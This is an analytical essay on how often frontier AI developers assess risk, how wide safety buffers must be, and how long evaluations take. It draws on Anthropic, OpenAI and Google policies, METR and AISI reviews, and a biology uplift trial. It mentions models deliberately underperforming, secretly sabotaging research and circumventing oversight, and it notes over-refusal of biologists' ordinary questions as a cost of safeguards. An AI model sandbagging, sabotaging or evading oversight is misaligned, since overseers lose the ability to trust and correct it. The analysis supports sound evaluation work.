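Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. The report assesses the company's public models, its riskiest internal ones and the safeguards on both. With fixed dates, nobody has to decide whether a change is big enough to matter, and a missed date is easy to recognise. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its public log of policy changes that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to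 six, because the shorter one had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

Scheduled reviews can also reveal problems unrelated to a new model. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers, and retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The fault was in a safeguard, so it would not have triggered a reassessment based on capability. However, the gap lasted nearly twice the longest interval between reports, which shows that scheduled reviews can miss such a fault.

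Anthropic published its first two Risk Reports in February and on 14 August 2026, a gap of about six months, which is close to the longest in its range. Since July, each report has had a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this so that staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. The August report covers models as of 15 July, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), so it used the full 30 days.

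If the next report takes the full six months, a model deployed on 16 July could wait seven months before a report covers it. In that time, effective compute would grow 3.6-fold at the normal rate and 13-fold at double that rate. Anthropic's rules for individual models, which apply between reports, shorten the wait for some models.

OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models. It can skip the update if a model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the European rules. The exception for an imminent release saves work on a model that will soon be superseded, but it applies more often when a company releases models faster. The older model may stay in use for months, with new tools and new users, without an updated report.

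A shared schedule also allows outsiders to compare companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents in use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Because the assessment did not depend on a model release, it could cover agents that only the companies' staff used. It was a pilot, though, and with a four-month doubling time, even good results would be out of date by the summer. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues published the first edition of their annual International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and had to issue an update that October.

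### Releases and models that stay inside the company

A release is an obvious time for an assessment, because the developer can still hold the model back. Anthropic publishes a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed publicly. OpenAI runs a set of automated evaluations before deployment and may run "light touch" ones when it updates a model.

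Rules tied to releases miss models that a company uses only internally. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models in 2026: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October. The Indian Express reports that users of the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR collected these estimates through informal polls and interviews, and they may well be inflated. Still, METR attributes the acceleration in Anthropic's research to unreleased models.

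Version 3.4 closes part of the gap by requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those it has publicly analysed. Effective compute grows by about 20% in 30 days at the normal rate and 43% at double that rate, so the deadline itself is reasonably tight.

The rule's weakness is that the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes its determination, and it sets no deadline for that. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company acknowledged, in documents for its planned share offering, that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed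 the early-warning threshold for automated research. If they had, Anthropic could have met the 30-day deadline and still responded late.

One remedy is to act on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated research, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have crossed the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy's definition covers expected as well as observed doublings. Acting on a forecast gives the safety team more time than waiting to test the finished model, but causes some false alarms.

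Another remedy is to require the assessment before anyone uses the model. Anthropic has long supported mandatory risk assessments for commercially released models, its chief executive Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He now wants a law that goes further. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training a new frontier model or deploy it internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the review process it already has before internal deployment. A check at that point removes the uncertainty about when the time limit for an assessment starts, because a company knows when it gives its staff a new model.

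### Incidents and new uses

An existing model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI updates its report on a model covered by EU law if it has reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds. It gives as examples further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or connections to other systems that materially raise the risk, and a serious incident.

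Incidents reveal problems that the developer's tests missed, and they provide evidence from real use. But someone has to notice them, as the eleven-month classifier gap shows. The first severe incident may already be the catastrophe, so reassessing risk after an incident is most useful when the incident is a near miss or a small failure.

### What the law requires, and for which models

OpenAI's six-monthly decision follows the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and adopts its exceptions. The European rules focus on models that companies place on the market, so they give outsiders little assurance about models that only a company's own staff can use.

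California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The three-month default is the same interval that Anthropic found too short for thorough testing in 2024. However, the law applies this schedule to reporting assessments, and gives developers much more freedom over when to carry them out.

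SB 53 requires developers to publish a report no later than the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. It gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. These incident deadlines are far shorter than any of the intervals between full assessments because a first incident report takes much less work.

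SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the wording of those documents matters. OpenAI applies its legal framework to internally deployed models only in some cases, for the risk that a model circumvents human oversight. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, in a list of criticisms reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, claims that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is correct, Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models rests on a policy that the company describes as voluntary.

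### Checks while a model is in training

Tests during training can detect a large capability gain before the run ends. Under version 2.2, Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, measured on data from relevant fields such as coding and science. If an existing model required stronger security than the company had in place, staff would also compare any new model in training with it, and would pause training if the new model became as capable.

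This is the only trigger that can fire partway through a sixfold jump. Its main weakness is that an unfinished model usually performs worse than the finished one will, because engineers have yet to fine-tune it or connect it to good tools. A low score halfway through is therefore weak evidence of safety. Thorough elicitation at every stage would solve this but would take far more staff time than automated tests. The least demanding useful arrangement is the one Anthropic used before, in which the results of frequent automated tests determine when a comprehensive assessment is due.

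Monitoring can also cover a model's behaviour during training, which matters most in reinforcement learning. A model that acts with tools can do damage before anyone has decided to deploy it. Anthropic includes training and evaluations in its offline monitoring, which reviews activity after it happens. This may reveal misbehaviour in time to change the training, but unlike real-time blocking, it cannot prevent a harmful action. Good behaviour also doesn't show how capable a model is, so a developer needs capability tests as well.

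Mathur reports that Anthropic now also assesses significant algorithmic advances before using them in training, both for safety and for how easy the resulting models will be to monitor. OpenAI's 2023 draft similarly treated a major algorithmic breakthrough as grounds for new tests. Assessing an algorithm before training is the earliest check available, but researchers can only estimate what the algorithm will do at full scale.

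### Thirty days for an outside review

Outsiders need time to check an assessment once a developer has finished it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic shares a Risk Report with external reviewers within a week of sending it to its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. It asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

The full procedure is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has judged to be past its threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request a review, but thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that it had not done so for the August report. The November announcement may not immediately make the full procedure compulsory, because it concerned expected models and the rule applies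 to models that a report covers.

METR reviewed parts of the August report anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October, 67 days after the report. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. METR's review of the section on automated research followed on 5 November, 83 days after the report. Neither date proves that a reviewer missed a deadline, because the 30 days run from receipt and these reviews were not compulsory.

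But the eleven-week investigation does suggest that 30 days is too short for a thorough check. METR examined extensive non-public data and found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted was open to several interpretations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore had to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

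Reviewers who read only the developer's report can work quickly, but they depend on the evidence the developer chose to include. METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate, and accepted the low-risk conclusion partly because of test results that came in after the model's release. It also recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, meaning evidence that changes before capability does. Such indicators would make a late review more useful. METR published its verdict on the July models 113 days after the coverage date, and by then Anthropic had finished training two more models.

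## How large a safety buffer has to be

Late reviews do less damage if the safety buffer is wide enough for the developer to act well before a model becomes dangerous. A buffer that is too narrow leaves the developer with a dangerous model and unfinished safeguards, while one that is too wide makes the developer spend heavily on safeguards for harmless models. The right width depends on how fast capability grows, how long an assessment cycle takes, and how reliable the tests are.

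### Test the new model, or leave room below the danger level

A developer can test the exact model it is about to release and hold it back if the results are bad. Alternatively, it can test an earlier, similar model against a lower threshold, set low enough that if the earlier model stays below it, the next model is very unlikely to be dangerous.

Testing the final model requires no forecast, but every week of testing delays the launch because the model is already finished. If the tests reveal a dangerous ability, the safeguards for it may not exist yet. A test just before release also comes too late to protect against theft of the weights or misuse by staff during internal deployment. Testing earlier models with a buffer lets the developer do most of the work without delaying the launch, and it gives early warning of dangerous abilities. But the developer then has to rely on a prediction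 about an untested model, and the lower threshold produces more false alarms.

OpenAI has mainly tested the models it plans to release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) relied on a buffer that the company planned to build into its "early warning evaluations". Anthropic's original 2023 policy also used a buffer, but by version 2.2 the company had moved to a looser mix of the two approaches. It could release a newly tested model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were sufficiently far from the thresholds.

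Google now combines the two methods. It assesses each new frontier model before the first external release and uses its alert thresholds as a buffer between full assessments. For later versions of the same model, it repeats the full assessment only if the capability gain could materially undermine its earlier judgement.

A test of the "final" model may be a test of an earlier version. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested one version of Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version completed both of the institute's simulated network attacks, including one that no model had completed before. If a developer tests a late training version and releases the finished model without lowering the threshold, it is relying on an earlier model's results with no buffer for capability gained since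 the test.

### The buffer formula

Suppose that a measure of capability doubles every D months and the cycle time, including the wait for the next check, is L months. In the worst case, where a model passes the trigger just after a check, capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) before the safeguards work. The highest safe trigger is therefore:

trigger = danger level / (M × 2^(L/D))

M is a margin for error, which would be 1 if the developer knew everything else exactly. The table uses a cycle time of six months and a danger threshold of a 40-hour time horizon. Both numbers are illustrative, and neither comes from a company's policy.

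| Doubling time | Buffer without a margin | Trigger without a margin | Trigger with a twofold margin | Cycle time that a fourfold buffer allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours | 11 hours | 14 months |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 14 hours | 7 hours | 8 months |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 10 hours | 5 hours | 178 days |

The last column comes from solving the formula for time. A buffer of size B allows a cycle time of D × log₂(B/M), so a fourfold buffer with no margin lasts two doublings, or 2D. Adding a twofold margin cuts this to one doubling, or D.

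A lower trigger is easier to test for, because the developer's tests only have to work at the trigger level. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so it could reliably detect a model crossing the other triggers but not the 22-hour one.

The developer can also use a smaller buffer if it is willing to stop. Under its first framework, Google DeepMind would pause further development or deployment if a model reached the alert level before the safeguards were ready, or else introduce extra measures such as more precise tests. If development stops, the buffer has to cover only the wait and the evaluation. If these take three of the six months, the required buffer at a four-month doubling time falls from 2.8-fold to 1.7-fold, but the developer accepts a three-month delay.

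The same reasoning applies to effective compute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* guessed that the company set its "yellow line" tests at least sixfold in effective compute below the real threshold. With a sixfold buffer, a fourfold rise between tests would have left a factor of 1.5 for everything else. That is about 2.2 months of progress at ninefold annual growth, or half as long if progress doubles in speed. Google DeepMind planned to test at every sixfold rise, which would have used up a sixfold buffer before the evaluation began.

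### Acceleration, jumps and the meaning of a time horizon

The formula gives too small a buffer if progress speeds up during the cycle. The exponent should be the number of doublings between the last check and working safeguards. Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to two halfway through a six-month cycle. There are 0.75 doublings in the first half and 1.5 in the second, so capability grows 4.8-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

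If progress runs *a* times as fast as planned for the whole cycle, the developer has to raise the original buffer to the power *a*. If the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic also applied to the time horizon, a 2.8-fold buffer would have to become 7.2-fold. To keep the 2.8-fold buffer, the developer would have to complete the cycle in a little over three months.

The buffer also has to be at least as large as the biggest step the developer expects from its next training run. If the last model was just below the trigger and the next is four times as capable, a 2.8-fold buffer fails however short the cycle is. SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, made a related point about OpenAI's 2023 draft framework, citing evidence that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold rise in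 compute. SaferAI preferred OpenAI's twofold testing interval to Anthropic's fourfold one because some other ability could conceivably change the risk over a threefold rise or less.

More fundamentally, the time horizon is only a proxy for danger. AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. AISI's hacking tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs, and its simulated company networks have no active defenders. Making a biological weapon takes knowledge and laboratory skill, which task length hardly measures. Doubling the horizon therefore might not double the danger, or might increase it by much more.

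Some researchers would express the buffer as a difference in risk instead. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively suggests setting one threshold two orders of magnitude below the next. If the upper threshold were an annual risk of 0.01% before safeguards, the lower one would be 0.0001%.

How long a hundredfold buffer lasts depends on how risk grows with capability. If risk were proportional to the time horizon and the horizon doubled every four months, the buffer would last more than two years. If risk grew with the cube of the horizon, it would last about nine months. Nobody has measured this relationship well enough to choose between these two cases, so SaferAI asked OpenAI to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm at each capability level, even if the first estimates were uncertain by a factor of ten.

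### How AISI's cyber forecasts fell behind

Forecasts of cyber capability are the best documented of those a safety team could have used to size a buffer. AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks and estimates the length of task they complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not yet know whether these two models are an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one.

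A developer with a six-month cycle would have chosen a 1.7-fold buffer using the November estimate. By the February estimate, it needed a 2.4-fold buffer, and the 1.7-fold one would have lasted only three and a half months. Multiplying the original buffer by an extra margin of 1.5 would have just covered this revision, but the next two models also exceeded the revised trend. With a twelve-month cycle, the same revision would have required a margin of 2.1. A shorter cycle therefore leaves less progress for the buffer to cover and less time for an error in the estimated pace to compound.

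The usual checks on a trend would not have warned the developer. When AISI left out any one model, its February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which corresponds to buffers of 2.8-fold and 2.3-fold. This shows that no single model determined the trend, but not whether the next models will follow it.

General software skill was also a poor predictor of the leap in hacking ability. AISI calculates from METR's data that including Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time for software tasks only from 4.2 months to 4, so a developer that had based its cyber buffer on this trend would have seen little reason to enlarge it.

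Another group, the firm Lyptus Research, found a slower trend. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus applied METR's method with the help of ten professional security experts. The doubling time was 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, which implies six-month buffers of 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold. The two groups use different tasks and success rates, so their estimates need not conflict. But a developer has to pick one, and a cautious developer would use the fastest credible estimate and add a margin.

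AISI's tests have also nearly reached their limit. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Such results give a lower bound on a model's ability but almost no upper bound. If the danger level lies above the difficulty of the longest task, a developer using such a test cannot tell how much of its buffer is left. AISI is now building harder evaluations, including some with active cyber defences.

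### How much margin to add for error

The safety buffer has to cover weak elicitation, improvements after the test, and errors in the forecast. AISI's testing shows how large the elicitation gap can be. To keep results comparable over time, AISI uses a simple agent setup and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, models succeed at the shorter tasks so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In its simulated network attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

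AISI's choice is sensible for measuring a trend, because the same handicap applies to every model. But a developer that sets its trigger from such scores has to correct for the handicap, and AISI's data don't show how large the correction should be. The correction needed may also be growing, since recent models benefit disproportionately from larger token budgets. The developer would do better to run separate tests without the handicap and compare those results with its danger level.

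SaferAI expects that within a year of a model's release, prompting, tools and fine-tuning will probably have improved beyond anything the evaluators tried. The part of the safety margin that covers these improvements therefore depends on how long the model stays in use, which may be much longer than an assessment cycle. Google tries to anticipate such gains by testing models with the kinds of software and extra computing power that others will probably use with them.

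Google treats AI research as an exception. Attackers might work much harder than the company's evaluators to bring out a model's hacking skills, but Google does not expect outsiders to try significantly harder than its own staff to use a model for AI research. It can therefore use its own rate of progress as evidence and allow less for what others might discover. This is reasonable as long as the staff use the best tools available and somebody measures their progress honestly.

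A test understates a model's danger if elicitation is weak, and later improvements widen the gap, so the two errors compound. Suppose each requires a margin of 1.5-fold, and forecast error requires another 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give a margin of about 3.4-fold. A six-month cycle with a four-month doubling time adds a further factor of about 2.8, which brings the full buffer to about 9.5-fold. Growth of that size takes about 13 months, so the developer has to act that long before it expects the danger.

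When progress is hard to predict, the necessary margin can quickly become too large to be practical, a limit that Google DeepMind's research plan acknowledges. In a simple calculation, forecast errors follow a normal distribution when measured in doublings, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of being late. If the standard deviation is one doubling, the margin for forecast error alone is 3.1-fold. If it is two doublings, the margin is 9.8-fold. For the same six-month cycle, the total buffer rises from about 9-fold to 28-fold, and the developer has to act 19 months ahead instead of 13, which may mean treating nearly every new model as dangerous.

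A model could also be just below the threshold in several areas at once, which SaferAI thinks might well be more dangerous than exceeding a single threshold. If developers set each threshold separately, SaferAI regards very large buffers as the only protection. Testing directly for dangerous combinations of skills seems less burdensome, at least where the developer can describe how one skill would assist another. For example, a tester could check whether a model that writes moderately good attack code can also deceive the staff who would have to install it.

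### When tests miss the danger

The calculation so far has assumed that a check reveals the trigger if the model has passed it, but real tests sometimes miss it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a formal model of the resulting delay. It places all dangers on one scale of severity, y, and assumes that tests can be ranked along it. The tests at each level have a detection rate r(y), and an evaluator estimates the AI model's danger as the highest level that any test detects.

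The model's true level is y_t. Tests for more severe abilities always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. The probability that it is no higher than y is:

F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

If the detection rate is a constant k, the chance of having detected that a model has passed a threshold y* is 1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)). This chance is zero at the threshold and grows as the model moves further beyond it, so even a fairly good test will usually detect the crossing late.

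In Bova and colleagues' first example, danger rises from 0 to 10 by one unit per time step and crosses the threshold at 5. Strong tests detect the crossing after an average of half a step. Tests with a quarter of that detection rate take one and a half steps, and in just under 10% of cases they never detect it.

Next, they reduced the detection rate to a low level for dangers above 6, as if the evaluators had run out of money for harder tests. The weaker set then missed the crossing 40% of the time, while the stronger one missed it about 10% of the time. The weaker set's average delay still fell to 1.27 steps, because the average includes only detected crossings. A developer that looks only at how quickly it detected past problems can likewise overlook the ones it missed.

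Where the threshold sits matters as much as how strong the tests are. When the researchers raised the threshold into a range that few tests cover, both sets of tests failed to detect that a model had crossed it more than 80% of the time. Setting the threshold lower, where testing is good, gives evaluators more chances to notice that a model has passed it.

The same formula gives the buffer that imperfect tests require. If the trigger is B units below the danger level, the chance of an alarm before the model becomes dangerous is 1 − exp(−kB), so a 90% chance requires B = 2.3/k. The delays in the first example correspond to detection rates (k) of about 2 and 0.5 per unit, so the strong tests need a buffer of 1.2 units and the weak ones 4.6, not counting progress made while the developer builds safeguards. If one unit were one doubling of a time horizon, the buffers would be 2.2-fold and 24-fold.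 On these numbers, better tests would reduce the buffer more than a faster cycle would.

This model measures the delay as an amount of progress rather than in months. Faster progress leaves the delay unchanged only if the tests stay equally sensitive, and Bova and colleagues doubt that they will. They expect competition between companies to leave less time and money for designing tests of severe dangers. The estimates would then look accurate for a while before suddenly falling far behind.

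They advise evaluators to divide a fixed budget between tests near the current level of capability and tests for more severe dangers. If evaluators run only the easier tests, the estimate falls further behind as models improve. If they test only at the threshold, they miss the trend leading up to it, and a company that sees no positive results may cut its testing. Starting late also leaves evaluators less time to build the same tests and less information about how fast the danger is growing.

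The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues explain that it is hard to infer detection rates from published evaluations. Real dangers do not fall on a single scale, and real tests also produce false positives. A model that deliberately underperforms could become harder to detect just as it becomes more dangerous. Even so, the weaker the tests are in practice, the further below the danger level the trigger has to be.

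### Early-warning levels in current frameworks

Google's alert thresholds are the clearest current example of a safety buffer. If the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate, Google may run its early-warning evaluations more often or change the alert thresholds. These are the two adjustments the formula calls for, a smaller L or a larger buffer. However, Google defines the buffer by its purpose and does not state its size as a factor or a number of months, so outsiders cannot check whether it still matches the pace of progress.

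In April 2026, Google added "tracked capability levels", which cover risks that are significant but less severe than those at its critical levels. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to AI research and misalignment, but not yet to cyberattacks. A model that reaches one needs safeguards proportionate to the risk. This gives the company some practice with safeguards before it needs the strictest ones. Google DeepMind (2025) also describes applying some mitigations before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development.

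Anthropic's experience shows why a single capability threshold is hard to use. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its pre-set capability levels turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models clearly approached a threshold, but the tests could not establish whether they had crossed it. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and has applied the relevant safeguards as a precaution.

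Anthropic decided not to rely solely on threshold assessments for research sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines the work it is given. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Comparing a new model with a known one is easier than judging it against a distant threshold. This approach also means the work starts earlier, because the report is due whether or not the new model has reached the threshold.

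Developers can also look for skills that a model must have before it can do something dangerous. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) calls these precursory capabilities and proposes using them as "penultimate redlines". The developer would promise specific safeguards for each precursor and, if possible, use a list shared by the whole industry. Tests for these skills could be more precise than a test for "meaningful assistance" with a weapon, and outsiders could more easily check whether a company had kept its promise.

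Pistillo acknowledges that researchers may not understand AI abilities well enough to list the precursors, or may not agree on them in time. An international standard usually takes about three years to develop, and the time horizon would grow 512-fold over those years if it doubled every four months. He replies that companies could start with the parts on which experts already agree, through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and leave formal standards for later. This would help with the delay, but a precursor works as a buffer only if it appears at least one cycle time before the danger. It would not give enough warning if a single training run produced both the precursor and the dangerous ability.

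### The cost of false alarms

Wide buffers make developers act on models that are still harmless. With a 9.5-fold buffer, a company would start to respond when its model had about a tenth of the dangerous time horizon. If it responded with every safeguard it had, security researchers might lose access to useful tools, and its model might refuse biologists' ordinary questions. Its staff would also spend time on defences against an ability that might not arrive for another year, if ever, and after many false alarms they may stop taking alarms seriously.

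But a developer doesn't have to apply the full set of safeguards as soon as an alarm is raised. Google first makes a closer assessment, and may then simply move the alert threshold. In that case, a false alarm requires only an evaluation and perhaps some expert advice. A developer could also respond in stages, starting to build filters and improve security at the alert, and restricting users only when more precise tests show that the danger is close. Safeguards that take longest to build should have the earliest trigger, because L is largest for them.

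This makes wide buffers much more practical, but it also gives the developer a way to explain away a warning. Bova and colleagues list this among the barriers to good testing. Under a tight deadline, a company may dismiss the first signs of danger as false positives and then put its remaining effort into justifying the dismissal. Where danger has so far risen slowly, they recommend writing down in advance which results to expect if current estimates are accurate and which would reveal a bias. The same practice would help here. Before running the tests, the developer should specify what would justify a higher alert threshold, and it should recalculate the warning time whenever it raises the threshold. At a four-month doubling time, raising the threshold by half shortens the warning time by about ten weeks.

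## How long evaluation takes and what haste costs

Ten weeks of warning is plenty for some evaluations but far too little for others. A computer can run a thousand software tests in about a day, but a trial of AI help in a biology laboratory took almost eight months from its first session to publication. To shorten its assessment cycle, a developer needs to know which parts of an evaluation depend on the speed of machines and which depend on the speed of people or living cells.

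### From threat model to verdict

An evaluation begins with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI to cause harm and which steps they could not manage without it. For a biological weapon, the person might be a novice who has a laboratory but lacks the skill to use it. Developers can reuse a threat model for later systems, so writing one need not delay every evaluation.

Evaluators then build tasks that stand in for those steps. METR published its original time-horizon suite in March 2025 and the enlarged version ten months later. In that time, it removed or revised 68 of the 170 original tasks, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily score well without doing the work. It also added 73 tasks from an existing collection after they passed its quality checks.

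Each task also needs a human baseline, which measures how long the task takes a person. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), relies on skilled people who know the field but have not seen the task before. The same baseline can be reused for every later model. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR used a very small and biased sample of its peers. A larger and more varied sample would improve the baseline but take longer to recruit.

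METR starts working with the model only at this stage. It sets up access and elicits the model's abilities on a small practice set, where staff choose the agent software and fix spurious failures. Staff then run each task in the main set six times, for about 1,000 runs in total. They search for runs in which the model cheated, and several people review the suspicious ones. In theory the runs take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair and people have to read the results.

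Expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model misbehave or assist with something dangerous, has no natural end point. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that outsiders can think of attacks the developer's own staff missed. But outsiders need access first, and the length of that access varies widely. Press reports describe six months for GPT-4 and a few days for some later OpenAI models. METR had 11 weeks inside Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, its access included internal test scores, data on how Anthropic trains its models, and interviews with the people who build them.

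Confidentiality and approval requirements add to the wait. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns that OpenAI could have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

Someone then has to decide what the results mean outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a group that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results apply beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluation at Stanford, added that results vary more as evaluators move from a single model to a system with tools, then to several agents working together. Extra runs reduce the random part of that variation, but they don't help evaluators judge whether the test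 resembles the real situation.

### What more computing power can shorten

Faster computers would barely shorten METR's procedure. If the runs take one day of a ten-day evaluation, making them instantaneous would save only that day, while halving the time people spend on the other nine days of work would save four and a half.

Hiring more people speeds up evaluation when they can work in parallel. Ten contractors can attempt ten tasks at once, but a 40-hour task still takes each of them at least a working week.

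Studies of how much people benefit from AI require human time by design. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a model fine-tuning script. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

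METR published these results on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). The work took eight hours, which accounts for almost none of that delay, and METR had already saved some time by publishing an unpolished note with less review than its research posts get.

Outside evaluators also have limited capacity. TecAdmin counts seven models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released within ten days that November. Two of Anthropic's share an underlying model, which leaves six to evaluate. A team that evaluated them one at a time, taking one to two weeks for each, would need six to twelve weeks. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that METR has about 30 people, and METR warns on its tracker that it may skip some releases entirely.

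### Eight months for a laboratory trial

Physical work sets a much firmer limit on speed. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help novices with the laboratory skills needed to make a virus. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the ordinary internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

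Participants received a goal for each task but no instruction in techniques, and had to work out the methods and materials themselves. The core sequence, which the researchers registered in advance as their main outcome, consisted of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

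The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group for a 90% chance:

n = 8.6 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

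Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two groups, and 8.6 is the factor for a 90% chance of detection in a one-sided test at the 5% level. Doubling the odds raises a success rate of 6.6% to 12.3%, so n is about 440. The trial would have needed almost 900 participants, nearly six times as many as it had. A laboratory of the same size would take most of a year to test that many people in successive eight-week cohorts.

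Finer measurements can provide more information from the same participants. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, with the clearest difference in cell culture (69% against 55%), and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. The researchers later pooled the data and estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis, so it is only suggestive, but it counts against reading the main result as proof that AI was useless.

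The trial also measured how well novices use AI. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the DNA task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents, and a beginner may not recognise these errors. More experienced users, or the same users with a better interface, might have gained more.

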